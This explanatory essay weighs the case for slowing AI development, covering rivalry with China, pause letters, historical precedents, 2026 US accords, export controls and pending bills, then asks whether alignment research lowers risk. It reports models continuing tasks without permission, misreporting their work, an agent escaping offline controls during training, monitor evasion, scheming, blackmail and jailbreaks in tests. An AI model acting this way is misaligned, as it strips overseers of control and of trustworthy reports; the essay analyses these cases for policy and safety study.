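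A law that covers every company in a country removes most of this problem at home. It would bind Facebook as well as OpenAI, so no one would have to choose between OpenAI in 2040 and Facebook in 2044. If the law has a computing threshold, as California's SB 53 does, a company can't escape it by calling its product a tool. The problem would remain with foreign rivals.

In 2025, Alexander returned to those rivals in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He estimated that the United States had ten times as much computing power as China, which he equated to a lead of one to two years. Testing for dangerous capabilities might cost a company $25 million, against perhaps $25 billion or more to train its next model. People at AI companies told him that delays and complications would cost more than the tests, so he estimated that the laws then under discussion would add 1% to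 training costs, and the next round perhaps another 1%. Together, these would reduce the American advantage from 10 times China's computing power to about 9.8 times. If a lead in time depends on the logarithm of computing power, that would shorten the lead by three to six days.

For comparison, he cited an estimate that selling advanced chips to China would cut the American advantage in new computing power from at least tenfold to about twofold. People who oppose safety laws because of China but support such sales are worrying about the wrong policy.

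Alexander's figures apply to laws about disclosure and testing, and they can't justify a law that makes companies wait. A law that sets the country back by three days gains only about three days for safety work. A one-year halt in the United States alone would use up half of a two-year lead or all of a one-year lead. His original objection therefore still applies to any national law strong enough to produce the slowdown its advocates want.

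How bad it would be to come second also matters. Alexander observed in *Most Technologies Aren't Races* that whoever "won" the race for electricity did not rule the world, and that every developed country now has electricity. If AI turns out to be similar, a short delay would do a country little harm. The fear of losing to China makes more sense for people who expect superintelligence, but they also have the most reason to fear building it too soon.

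Grace complained that "we" in these arguments nearly always meant the United States or the safety community. If American politicians would accept a slowdown but fear that China would race ahead, China is in an excellent position to propose one, and someone could tell the Chinese that. She had written to about a thousand machine-learning researchers in Asia for a survey, and perhaps a hundred had replied, much as Americans did. Governments might also adopt similar rules separately, since none wants to lose power to machines.

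In the interview she made what she called a wild proposal, that the United States slow down a great deal on its own. China would see a rival give up something valuable and might conclude that the danger was real. In her game, the move works if China puts the danger between 0.45 and 0.9, because China then does best by copying a rival that holds back. If China thinks the danger is lower and the American example doesn't change its mind, it will build alone and take the prize. The proposal therefore relies on changing what the Chinese government believes, and talks between scientists could attempt that while requiring the United States to give up much less.

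An international agreement leaves the fewest rivals free to race. Nora Belrose opposed even that in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023). She thought a pause in only some countries would have bad side effects, and that enforcing a worldwide one would probably take a global government. If a worldwide pause worked, she put the chance of tyranny at 30% to 40%, compared with a 1% to 2% chance of an existential catastrophe from a technical failure of alignment. By those estimates, tyranny under a pause is at least 15 times as likely as the catastrophe. Someone who put the AI risk at 19% and the chance of tyranny at 5% would reach the opposite conclusion.

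One of her critics agreed that one company or country halting alone would help "the least responsible actors". But he wanted governments to start monitoring computing power and build up an international regime, and he noted that the world had contained nuclear weapons fairly well without a global dictatorship. *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* likewise finds that long restrictions on other technologies have not led to a global police state. The argument is then about enforcement and political power, because careless developers would gain only if they managed to cheat or their governments stayed out of the agreement.

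### How the people who tried it see it now

Grace signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on training the largest models. She knew the objection that a short pause might eliminate the leading company's lead and make the race faster afterwards. She thought it might be better not to pause if six months were all anyone could ever get. But she expected a small pause to make a longer one more likely, and thought even a failed letter would help the next attempt if it got enough attention.

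Another forum member reacted hesitantly to a draft of her essay. About a year and a half later, the same person judged that the essay had probably been very influential and ranked it among the most important posts of 2022. Around the time it appeared, the reviewer and many others had begun to pursue a slowdown. The reviewer still thought most of its arguments were good, but was troubled by how people had used them. The arguments that won support were often about lost jobs, copyright, disinformation or AI's effect on romance. Those complaints would also count against much harmless technology, and the reviewer found it hard to work with allies who made them without starting to share those allies' views.

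This experience exposes a weakness in Grace's argument that regulators don't need to understand AI to slow it down, because clumsy rules slow things down every day. That is probably true of AI as a whole, but a coalition worried about copyright and unfair hiring will ask for rules on those subjects. Alexander's 2025 essay cites a 2024 Colorado law under which schools, hospitals and businesses that use AI to make decisions must assess it every year for discrimination. He thought such rules would discourage small organisations from using AI, and that China hoped to win by using AI widely. The rules would hardly burden a careless company training a frontier model.

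## Can AI developers be constrained in practice?

Since 2023, researchers, companies and governments have tried to slow or control AI development with open letters, voluntary agreements, export controls and laws. Few of these efforts have visibly delayed anyone, and when an American company held back a model, the delay seems to have lasted weeks. Scientists in other fields have sometimes done better. People who want to constrain AI developers often cite the physicists who kept discoveries about nuclear fission out of print and the biologists who paused some genetic experiments until they agreed on safety rules.

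### How physicists kept a secret

In January 1939, Leo Szilárd learned that a neutron could split a uranium atom. If each split released more than one new neutron, the reaction could sustain itself and perhaps power a bomb. Szilárd wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to stop publishing on the subject. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) reconstructs what happened from letters and interviews. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, first answered "Nuts!" but later agreed to go along with the majority.

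By early April, Szilárd and his friends had won over the Columbia team, a group in Washington, Niels Bohr and two prominent British physicists. They had also brought in the editor of the *Physical Review*, who handled nearly every important American physics paper. Under their plan, authors would still submit papers to establish who had been first, but the journals would withhold them from publication.

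Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused. Joliot disliked secrecy on principle, and his team feared losing credit and funding to anyone who broke the agreement. They found it hard to believe that everyone would keep it, since the proposal came from two refugees rather than from Fermi or Bohr. A mistaken press release also led them to think the Americans had already published. On 22 April they reported that each split released three or four neutrons. Physicists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and Columbia published its own results.

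The physicists succeeded a year later, as France was falling to the German army. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin asked journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee, which circulated the sensitive ones privately and promised the authors credit later. Smyth's official American account of the bomb project, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, called the arrangement purely voluntary and very successful. But in June 1940 two physicists at Berkeley published a step towards plutonium because they hadn't noticed its connection with fission.

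The most valuable secret may have been that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which makes it suitable for reactors. Fermi lost his temper when Szilárd asked him to withhold this result, but agreed when a senior colleague asked too. German scientists mismeasured carbon's absorption and turned to a rare form of hydrogen they could never get enough of. Weart thinks publishing the result might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Katja Grace, who studied the same episode for MIRI, concluded that Szilárd probably slowed the German project, but that this may have mattered little because the project fell far behind for other reasons, according to MIRI's *New report* (2015).

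Szilárd needed the agreement of only a few laboratories and journals, and any breach would appear in print for anyone to see. AI researchers can post a paper online without asking an editor. An American law that forced them to keep results secret would have to block publication in advance, which the constitutional protection of speech makes very difficult.

The physicists' secrecy also did nothing to slow the United States, which went on to build the bomb. Their secrecy is a good precedent for keeping knowledge from a rival, but it gives little reason to think that everybody can be made to slow down.

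### Why the biologists' pause held

The biologists did stop their own work. In 1973 they learned how easily they could join DNA from different species, and some feared that bacteria carrying dangerous new genes might escape from a laboratory. In July 1974, a committee led by Paul Berg of Stanford University asked scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. According to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991), one kind could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA from other viruses or from plasmids, the small loops of DNA that bacteria can pass to each other.

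Many scientists protested against the pause in recombinant DNA research, but everyone complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to resume the research under strict rules. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines in July 1976 that matched each type of experiment to a level of containment. The lowest level was ordinary laboratory practice, and the highest required airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on the way out.

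This pause was much less demanding than most proposals for AI. It covered a narrow set of experiments for about seven months, and it required agreement within a small profession whose leading members could fit into one conference centre. Biologists had little to gain from breaking it secretly, since scientists built their reputations by publishing. The NIH also funded the vast majority of the American research and could withdraw its money from anyone who ignored the guidelines. Legislators proposed various controls, but none became law.

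The feared dangers turned out to be minimal, so the pause did little harm, but it also didn't prevent any identifiable disaster. In another essay, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, Berg (2004) credited Asilomar's success to scientists who raised the alarm themselves and acted before an entrenched opposition formed. He doubted that the same method would work for newer disputes, such as those over stem cells and genetically modified crops, partly because of economic self-interest.

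His doubt is even stronger for AI. A frontier developer can profit from a result it never publishes, so outsiders may not notice a breach. No public agency pays for its research, so the closest substitute for the NIH's control over funding is control over advanced chips, which only a few companies can supply.

A later agreement among biologists did fail. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit called it irresponsible to create gene-edited babies before scientists had settled the safety questions and society had broadly agreed. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had done it. Many laboratories had the necessary tools, and most of the world learned of the breach only after twins had been born. A Chinese court sent him to prison. The breach did not start a race, and Grace still counts human genetic modification among the valuable technologies that countries barely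 pursue, even without an explicit agreement between them. With AI, a single breach could cause the catastrophe, although far fewer organisations can afford to commit one.

### Letters and promises

Supporters of an AI pause tried to get a similar voluntary agreement in March 2023. The open letter that Grace signed, published by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, asked every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Prominent AI researchers and Elon Musk signed it, but no frontier developer announced a pause, and Musk unveiled a new AI company, xAI, less than four months later. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report their largest training runs to the government, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The letter may have helped put AI risk on the political agenda, but nobody can show that it caused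 Biden's order.

The same institute published the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the researchers whose work led to modern AI. Both careful and careless developers carried on. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced plans for a bill to ban superintelligence permanently, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

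After Coxon resigned from Anthropic, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on 12 September urging a slower pace of AI development. Three other company heads, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis and Musk, agreed with him. Trump replied two days later that the idea of AI destroying the world was a "hoax".

On 29 September, Trump signed a White House accord with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI. Each company promised internal controls on its models, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and supervision by an independent board committee. Trump called these standards "morally binding", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, but they are not legally binding. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. CNA's *US administration officials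 met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies later agreed to hire auditors by 31 December 2026 and to adopt minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027.

The accord covers all five of the largest American developers, so no one has to guess which of them are careless. But a company can meet all the accord's terms without training models any more slowly. Scott Kupor, vice chair of the task force that oversees AI policy, said in an interview covered by MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* that he opposes a broad slowdown because rival countries would continue. The summer's security incidents and the alarm they caused probably did more to bring about the accord than any campaign by safety researchers.

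The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November, is weaker still. The Next Web reported that it promises outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, while Google, Meta, the United States and China did not. It has not slowed any developer so far, and a developer that dislikes the terms can stay out, which is the weakness Scott Alexander worried about.

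### Two cases in which a model was held back

The US government has held back models more directly. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order inviting developers to give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft. The order expressly ruled out compulsory approval. One critic, quoted in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, called the order a victory for the people in the administration who worried about safety.

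Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. Anthropic withdrew both until 1 July. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted. According to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI did so under pressure and objected to making the process permanent. *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026) described the result as licensing, and a Lawfare analysis in October reached the same conclusion.

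The government's June export order kept Anthropic's two best models from customers for 19 days, but it did not stop Anthropic from training new ones or apply to Chinese open-weight models. The company it hurt most presents itself as especially careful. Safety researchers had some indirect influence, because concern about what Anthropic's Mythos could do in a cyberattack seems to have helped produce the order, but there is no sign that they asked for it. Saif Khan, a former government adviser quoted by PYMNTS, complained that the administration had hired no experts for such work and was approving models by an "almost vibes-based system".

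Safety staff had a much clearer part in OpenAI's decision in September to scrap GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. No law required OpenAI to scrap it. In internal tests, Astra sometimes continued a task without asking for permission and did not always report accurately what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and on communicating with users, according to The Irish Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

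The delay was short. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was on the market by 18 November, when the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked it among the two best models available. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold this model back, because customers have little use for an assistant that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work. The decision is therefore good evidence that a safety team can stop a flawed product, but weaker evidence that it could stop a profitable one whose dangers customers wouldn't notice.

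In another decision that month, OpenAI interrupted development itself. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training got past the controls meant to keep it offline and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about two and a half hours. OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most powerful models until it had added precautions, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Neither decision bound OpenAI's competitors.

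### Chip controls

Restrictions on chips could cause longer delays. Chinese developers had been renting advanced Nvidia chips in data centres outside China. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required a licence for chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The Chinese developer Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses access to these overseas chips entirely, according to unnamed sources cited by The Business Times that month.

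That would be a bigger slowdown than any letter or voluntary accord has produced, but it is still a forecast, and licences, smuggling or Chinese chips could make the slowdown smaller. The rule also restricts companies by nationality, regardless of how careful they are, so it wouldn't restrict a careless American developer. Its main purpose is to preserve an American advantage. Some safety researchers support chip controls, but the rule fits a policy of competing with China that doesn't depend on their arguments.

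### Binding law

California, New York and Illinois now have laws on frontier models. California's SB 53 requires careful and careless developers alike to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored a stronger California bill in 2024, which the governor vetoed, and SB 53 followed a year later. There is no public evidence that any of these laws has delayed a model.

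The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. To offer such a model in the EU, a developer must assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties began in August 2025. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

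Yoshua Bengio and other independent experts led the drafting of a voluntary code that explains how to comply with the EU AI Act. Meta refused to sign the code, but the Act still applies to the company, which is an advantage of law over promises. The Act could delay or block a model's release in Europe, but it does not stop a developer from training models elsewhere.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals in the US Congress that would go further. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, whereas the July version of the FRONTIER Act would, for three years, have overridden state rules on how companies build models, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

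- **The FRONTIER Act** relies on independent organisations to check developers and sets no binding federal safety standards.
- **The MONITOR Act** would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act** would place government evaluators inside companies and have them test models before the companies use them internally. The government could also require developers to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow.

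The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three proposals that directly targets the pace of development, and the only one with a Republican backer. But most of its measures, other than emergency powers to halt development, would take effect only after 18 months. Jaffe and Sherburn found that the best models' efficiency at choosing experiments was doubling every three months. If that continued, their efficiency would increase 64-fold in those 18 months. All three proposals would cover careless developers in the United States, but none has passed.

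### Would large companies write the rules?

A common objection is that large companies welcome regulation because their smaller competitors can't afford it. OpenAI asked in June for compulsory testing of the most powerful models before release. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* suggests that the request reflected business interests as well as real concern, since the tests would favour rich companies and could shut cheaper Chinese models out of the American market.

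Legislators can partly address this by exempting smaller companies from the heaviest duties, as SB 53 does. By Alexander's estimates, testing also costs so little compared with training that it is unlikely to be what keeps small companies out. Trump made the opposite complaint, that leaders of AI companies were asking for rules that would bankrupt their own companies.

A more serious problem is that companies can influence the rules. Under the White House accord, companies hire their own auditors and meet to agree on best practices. A careless company could choose a lenient auditor and argue for weak standards. This would be harder if all companies faced the same tests and auditors reported to the government.

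### Rules that miss the danger

Even a well-meant rule can measure the wrong thing. Reddy explains in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that the June order told security agencies to build a classified test of models' cyber capabilities. A model that deceived its developers but was a mediocre hacker might pass easily. GPT-6.1 Astra had the kind of fault such a test could miss.

Rules that apply only at release can also come too late. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, and the agent that got online in September was still in training. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, an institute that studies law and AI, therefore wants compulsory incident reports, powers to investigate and more information about how companies use models internally. The SAFE AI Act's tests before internal use would close part of this gap, but they would miss an accident during training unless the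 regulator also set rules for training.

These are reasons to write better rules rather than to have none. But they weaken the argument that any rule helps if it slows companies down, because a company that spends months preparing for a test of the wrong risk loses time without making its model safer.

### Who controls the government?

The June intervention gave people who fear state power a good example of what they fear. Law professor Alan Rozenshtein called the letter to Anthropic "standardless" and noted that the company was already fighting a Pentagon blacklisting in court. A Harvard Law Review essay doubted that export law fitted the case. The administration reportedly finished its testing framework in August but kept the text secret, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

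The James Madison Institute, a think tank, explains how such a power could grow. If a company can't earn money from a model until officials approve it, those officials can make demands in exchange for approval. They might first ask for reasonable safety measures and later for control over what the model may tell people.

Amodei has argued that the government should be able to block a model that outside assessment finds unacceptably dangerous, but only with protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. A law could provide that protection with a published standard, a requirement that officials give reasons, and a right for companies to appeal to a court. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have created compulsory licensing without authority from Congress. Without such legislation, officials have used powers meant for controlling exports, so people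 who want to restrain the government also have a reason to support it.

Good procedures would not remove the danger of tyranny, because emergency powers are useful only if officials can act quickly, which leaves less time for review. A worldwide ban would also require much more intrusive monitoring than a licensing law, so someone who fears tyranny as much as Nora Belrose does could reasonably accept the law and still reject the ban.

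### Lost benefits and public opinion

Delay can also lead to deaths. Grace gives the example of vaccines against strep A. American regulators banned human trials of them from the 1970s to the 2000s, although strep A infections killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. If AI speeds up medical research as much as its developers hope, people will die during a pause who would otherwise have lived.

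About 60 million people die each year. Suppose that advanced AI would have prevented a tenth of those deaths, so delaying it by a year leads to six million deaths. With 8.2 billion people alive, the delay saves more lives than it loses if it lowers the probability of extinction by more than about 0.07 percentage points. For anyone who puts the risk at 5%, that is a small reduction to expect from a year of safety work. But if the delay doesn't lower the risk, or lets a more dangerous developer take the lead, those six million people die for no benefit.

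Many Americans seem willing to accept some delay. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey in early 2026, 65% of respondents, and 53% of Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). An AP-NORC poll in October found that most adults think AI is developing too fast. In December, Hashim and colleagues reported that voters in a poll for their own publication, Transformer, wanted the next president to back a slowdown.

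This removes one obstacle to the majoritarian strategy that Yudkowsky considered so difficult, since campaigners no longer have to persuade most of the public that AI needs regulation. But these poll results don't show how many people would give up a useful product or change their vote to get a slowdown. Politicians who oppose strong rules may expect that few would, and the companies affected can spend far more than safety advocates.

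## Does alignment research lower the risk, or speed up AI?

Laws and promises have slowed AI developers very little so far, so a lot depends on whether alignment research works better. It can make AI safer no matter which developer gets ahead, but only if researchers find a method that works, developers adopt it, and it keeps working on more capable systems. If each had an independent 50% chance, the research would succeed one time in eight. It could also do harm by making AI more useful, which would speed up its development, or by making developers comfortable with bigger risks.

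### Have researchers found methods that work?

Some methods do well in tests. In 2025, OpenAI and the research organisation Apollo Research tested models for scheming, which means hiding misaligned aims from the people in charge. They trained models to read a set of safety principles and reason about them before acting. This training cut covert actions by a factor of about 30 in some models, according to *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025).

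OpenAI later designed a test based on the Hugging Face incident. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and a chance to exceed its authority. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards OpenAI puts on its products, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time. GPT-6 Astra never did, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. But known failures are easier to fix. A later version, GPT-6.1 Astra, still carried on with some tasks without asking permission, which is partly why OpenAI scrapped it.

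A model might also behave well only because it recognises a test. Interpretability researchers hoped to settle such doubts by looking inside the model. They first looked for artificial neurons that each stood for one concept, and found none. In 2023 they had more success with combinations of neurons, called features, and the field received tens of millions of dollars. Within two years the features had begun to look unreliable. Different teams found different features in the same model, and a feature labelled "God" might respond to text unrelated to religion. Tools built on features generally did no better than simpler methods at jobs such as detecting lies, according to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*.

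Two leading teams have since changed their priorities. Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind said in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it would focus on problems where it could check whether its tools helped. On 3 December 2026, Jack Lindsey announced a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team had found it too difficult to explain a model's mechanisms completely, and would now favour safety work that could prove useful within 18 months.

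Lindsey's team has had more success translating a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic trained Claude to do this with its own activity, and now uses such tools to help monitor its models at work. The team doesn't consider these tools reliable enough to be the main defence. In response to the doubt about test results, the team has also altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity to make the model less aware of being tested.

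Some people think the field has been too pessimistic. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the startup Goodfire argued that researchers had misread the evidence that models pack unrelated concepts together. For example, one well-known neuron responds to fox faces and the fronts of cars, which seem unrelated but are both pointed. In 2023 he had interpreted 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an old language model. With modern AI tools, he found a single main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*.

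Nanda replied that a neuron for pointed objects could still be part of a plan to take over the world when it fired together with another neuron. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, which make about 47 billion possible pairs, and current models are far larger. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, called the work an important update but didn't think interpretability was about to be solved. So researchers have useful tools and improving test results, but they still can't verify a model's goals.

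### Do less careful developers use them?

Learning from human feedback spread because it improved products. There is only indirect evidence on whether methods with less commercial appeal spread too, and it comes from comparing how different companies' models behave. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) put models into fictional situations where they could blackmail someone or leak information. Mistral-Large did so in 85% of its decisions and OpenAI's o3-mini in 1%.

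They also tried jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. One well-known jailbreak failed completely against 11 of 22 models, so basic defences had spread quite widely. In an expanded set of 41 models from 12 developers, models with similar scores on knowledge tests differed in safety. Seven of the developers had at least three models each. Among their models, after adjusting for knowledge, the developer accounted for roughly a third of the variation in rankings on blackmail and leaking, and more than half on jailbreaks.

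This fits the worry that some companies ignore published methods, but they may instead have used the methods badly or worked on different problems. Some of the companies that were behind are catching up. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) finds that the developers of Qwen, GLM and Mistral emphasized safety more in 2025 while making their models more capable.

A forum post, *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p(doom)*, argues that the research can be harmful if only cautious companies add the safeguards that researchers recommend, because those companies slow down and reckless ones take the lead. The post describes the claim that safety slows companies down as its weakest premise, and the claim is false for some safety methods.

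In the earlier example with two developers, the careful developer had a 60% chance of being first, and the total risk was 0.36. Suppose it alone adopts a method that cuts the danger of its system from 0.2 to 0.15 but slows it down. The total risk falls only if its chance of being first stays above about 53%. If the method lowers that chance by more than about seven percentage points, the total risk rises, even though the developer's own system is safer.

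Companies that worry about safety also drop commitments that could slow them down. Anthropic had promised to stop training if its models' capabilities got too far ahead of its ability to make them safe. It gave up that promise in February 2026, and one executive said it made little sense to bind the company alone if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends measuring how much performance each safe design loses, then reducing that loss. This may do more to get safety methods adopted than inventing new ones.

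### Do they keep working as models improve?

*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* attacked models of many sizes and found no general link between size and safety. Larger models resisted attacks better in the Gemma family but worse in other families, including Llama and Qwen. Two versions built on the same base model could also differ greatly in safety, which suggests that a developer's choices in later training matter more than size.

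Wang and colleagues first found that more knowledgeable models did worse on blackmail and leaking, with a correlation of −0.44 across 21 models. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no relationship.) Across 40 models, the correlation was −0.16, and they could not tell whether the difference was due to chance. Capability alone doesn't seem to fix this problem, but there is no clear sign that it makes it worse.

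Monitoring gives more cause for concern. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers use monitors to check this text for signs of bad intentions. GPT-6 Astra can evade such monitors when testers instruct it to, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI also found that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. The forum post *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* questions whether some of this improvement is good news, since a model that is harder to monitor might only look better aligned.

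Suppose, for illustration, that a model misbehaves in 1% of tasks and its monitor catches 90% of those cases, so misbehaviour goes unnoticed in 0.1% of tasks. If its successor misbehaves half as often but the monitor catches only 60% of cases, the unnoticed share rises to 0.2%. The developer would detect less misbehaviour even though undetected misbehaviour had doubled. To say whether a new model is safer, a developer has to know both how often it misbehaves and what share of those cases the monitor catches, and that share is hard to measure when the model is good at hiding its misbehaviour.

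### The side effects of learning from human feedback

Alignment research can also advance capabilities as a side effect, which is called a capability externality. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) describes a researcher who raises a model's score on a safety test by making the whole model more intelligent, and this may not lower the total risk. The paper recommends reporting the effect on capabilities with every safety result.

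The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Paul Christiano worked on it at OpenAI from 2017 as a first step towards harder problems, such as how people could judge answers they don't understand. His colleagues later applied it to OpenAI's products, and the company used it in ChatGPT, whose release in November 2022 started a race between Google and Microsoft.

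Christiano defended the work two months later in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023). He argued that researchers need to try simple solutions before they can study how those fail. He thought RLHF mattered little to profits at the time, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. He also thought somebody else would have developed it as its value grew, and that safety researchers were a small part of the field and were not trying to speed it up. He made a wild guess that his own work from 2017 to 2020 had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

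He also thought avoiding the method would create an overhang. People would underestimate what AI could do, invest too little for a while, and then rush to invest once they realised their mistake.

In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, one critic estimated that ChatGPT alone had done as much for capabilities as an extra $10 billion of investment, mostly because it was trained with human feedback. The critic doubted that others would soon have done the same, because only OpenAI and Anthropic had set up their own systems for such training, and many of Anthropic's staff had come from OpenAI. The critic saw further evidence in Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which misbehaved in early 2023. Microsoft had apparently trained it without human feedback, and it looked much harder to sell.

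Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded largely because it was easy to use and because the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He thought people would have found out soon anyway, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4. He and the critic agreed that $10 billion might be 2% to 5% of a year's AI investment, broadly defined. Christiano estimated that releasing ChatGPT had brought advanced AI forward by one to four weeks. The critic estimated 8 to 16 weeks, because much of the new money went directly into pursuing AGI.

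Christiano found a different criticism more convincing, that safety researchers could have waited for larger models and let somebody else develop the basic method. He had expected the more advanced methods that build on human feedback to start working with fairly small models, but they needed models about 100 times larger.

In *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (February 2023), a reply to Christiano, the AI safety company Conjecture argued that markets don't quickly find every useful idea, because few people work at the frontier. For example, asking a model to reason step by step greatly improves its answers, but the trick took a few years to spread beyond a small circle of enthusiasts, and companies began training models to do it only once it was well known. If alignment researchers had publicised it sooner to avoid an overhang, they would just have sped up AI. Conjecture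 also argued that small accelerations add up if every researcher excuses their own, and that money and prestige make people too ready to believe such excuses.

Conjecture also argued, less convincingly, that a small early gain has large consequences later because progress is exponential. If capabilities double every year, a 1% gain produces a growing gap in capability, but it brings every later milestone forward by only about five days. An early gain saves more time than that only if it increases the rate of growth, for instance by attracting investors. ChatGPT did attract them, so on this point the critic in the comments had a better argument than Conjecture.

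Even the critic's estimate is only a few months. If another year of preparation would lower the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point, losing four weeks would raise it by about 0.08 points and losing 16 weeks by about 0.3. The work on human feedback was worthwhile if it lowered the risk by more than that, directly or by helping later research, but nobody has shown that it did. Still, a side effect of this size is more a reason to choose alignment projects carefully than to give them up.

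### Safety research that is really capabilities research

Speeding up AI is harder to excuse if the "safety" work would have happened anyway. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how often this happens. They combined 26 chat models' scores on a dozen ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score per model, using the single weighting that captured the most variation, about 71% of it. Then they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. In all the benchmarks below, a higher score means a safer model.

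| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages (used in research on supervising AI) | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving the kind of answers people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups of people equally | 0.33 |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting prompts that people wrote to defeat refusals | −0.31 |
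| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

About half of the safety benchmarks that Ren and colleagues studied mostly measured general capability. A company could improve its score on those by training a bigger model and then advertise the result as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing, and they advise researchers to leave problems that shrink as models improve to the companies and work on those that persist or get worse. Sycophancy is a good candidate, because the more capable models flattered their users more.

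The method is limited because a correlation across different models doesn't show what a particular safety technique does to one of them. A technique might make a model much more truthful without making it more intelligent, even though truthful models tend to be intelligent. The result can also depend on the measure used. When Ren and colleagues tested calibration, which is whether a model is right as often as its stated confidence implies, one standard measure had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy and another only 0.20.

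Wang and colleagues found the same dependence in newer models. In one benchmark, R-Judge, a model reads records of AI agents at work and decides which are unsafe. The official score correlated at 0.76 with general knowledge, but the share of harmless records that a model correctly recognised correlated at only 0.16. A program that answered "unsafe" every time would have beaten 5 of the 21 models on the official score. In Wang and colleagues' own early results, from seven models, better judgement of harmless records seemed to go with worse behaviour on harmful tasks, but the relationship vanished with 18 models.

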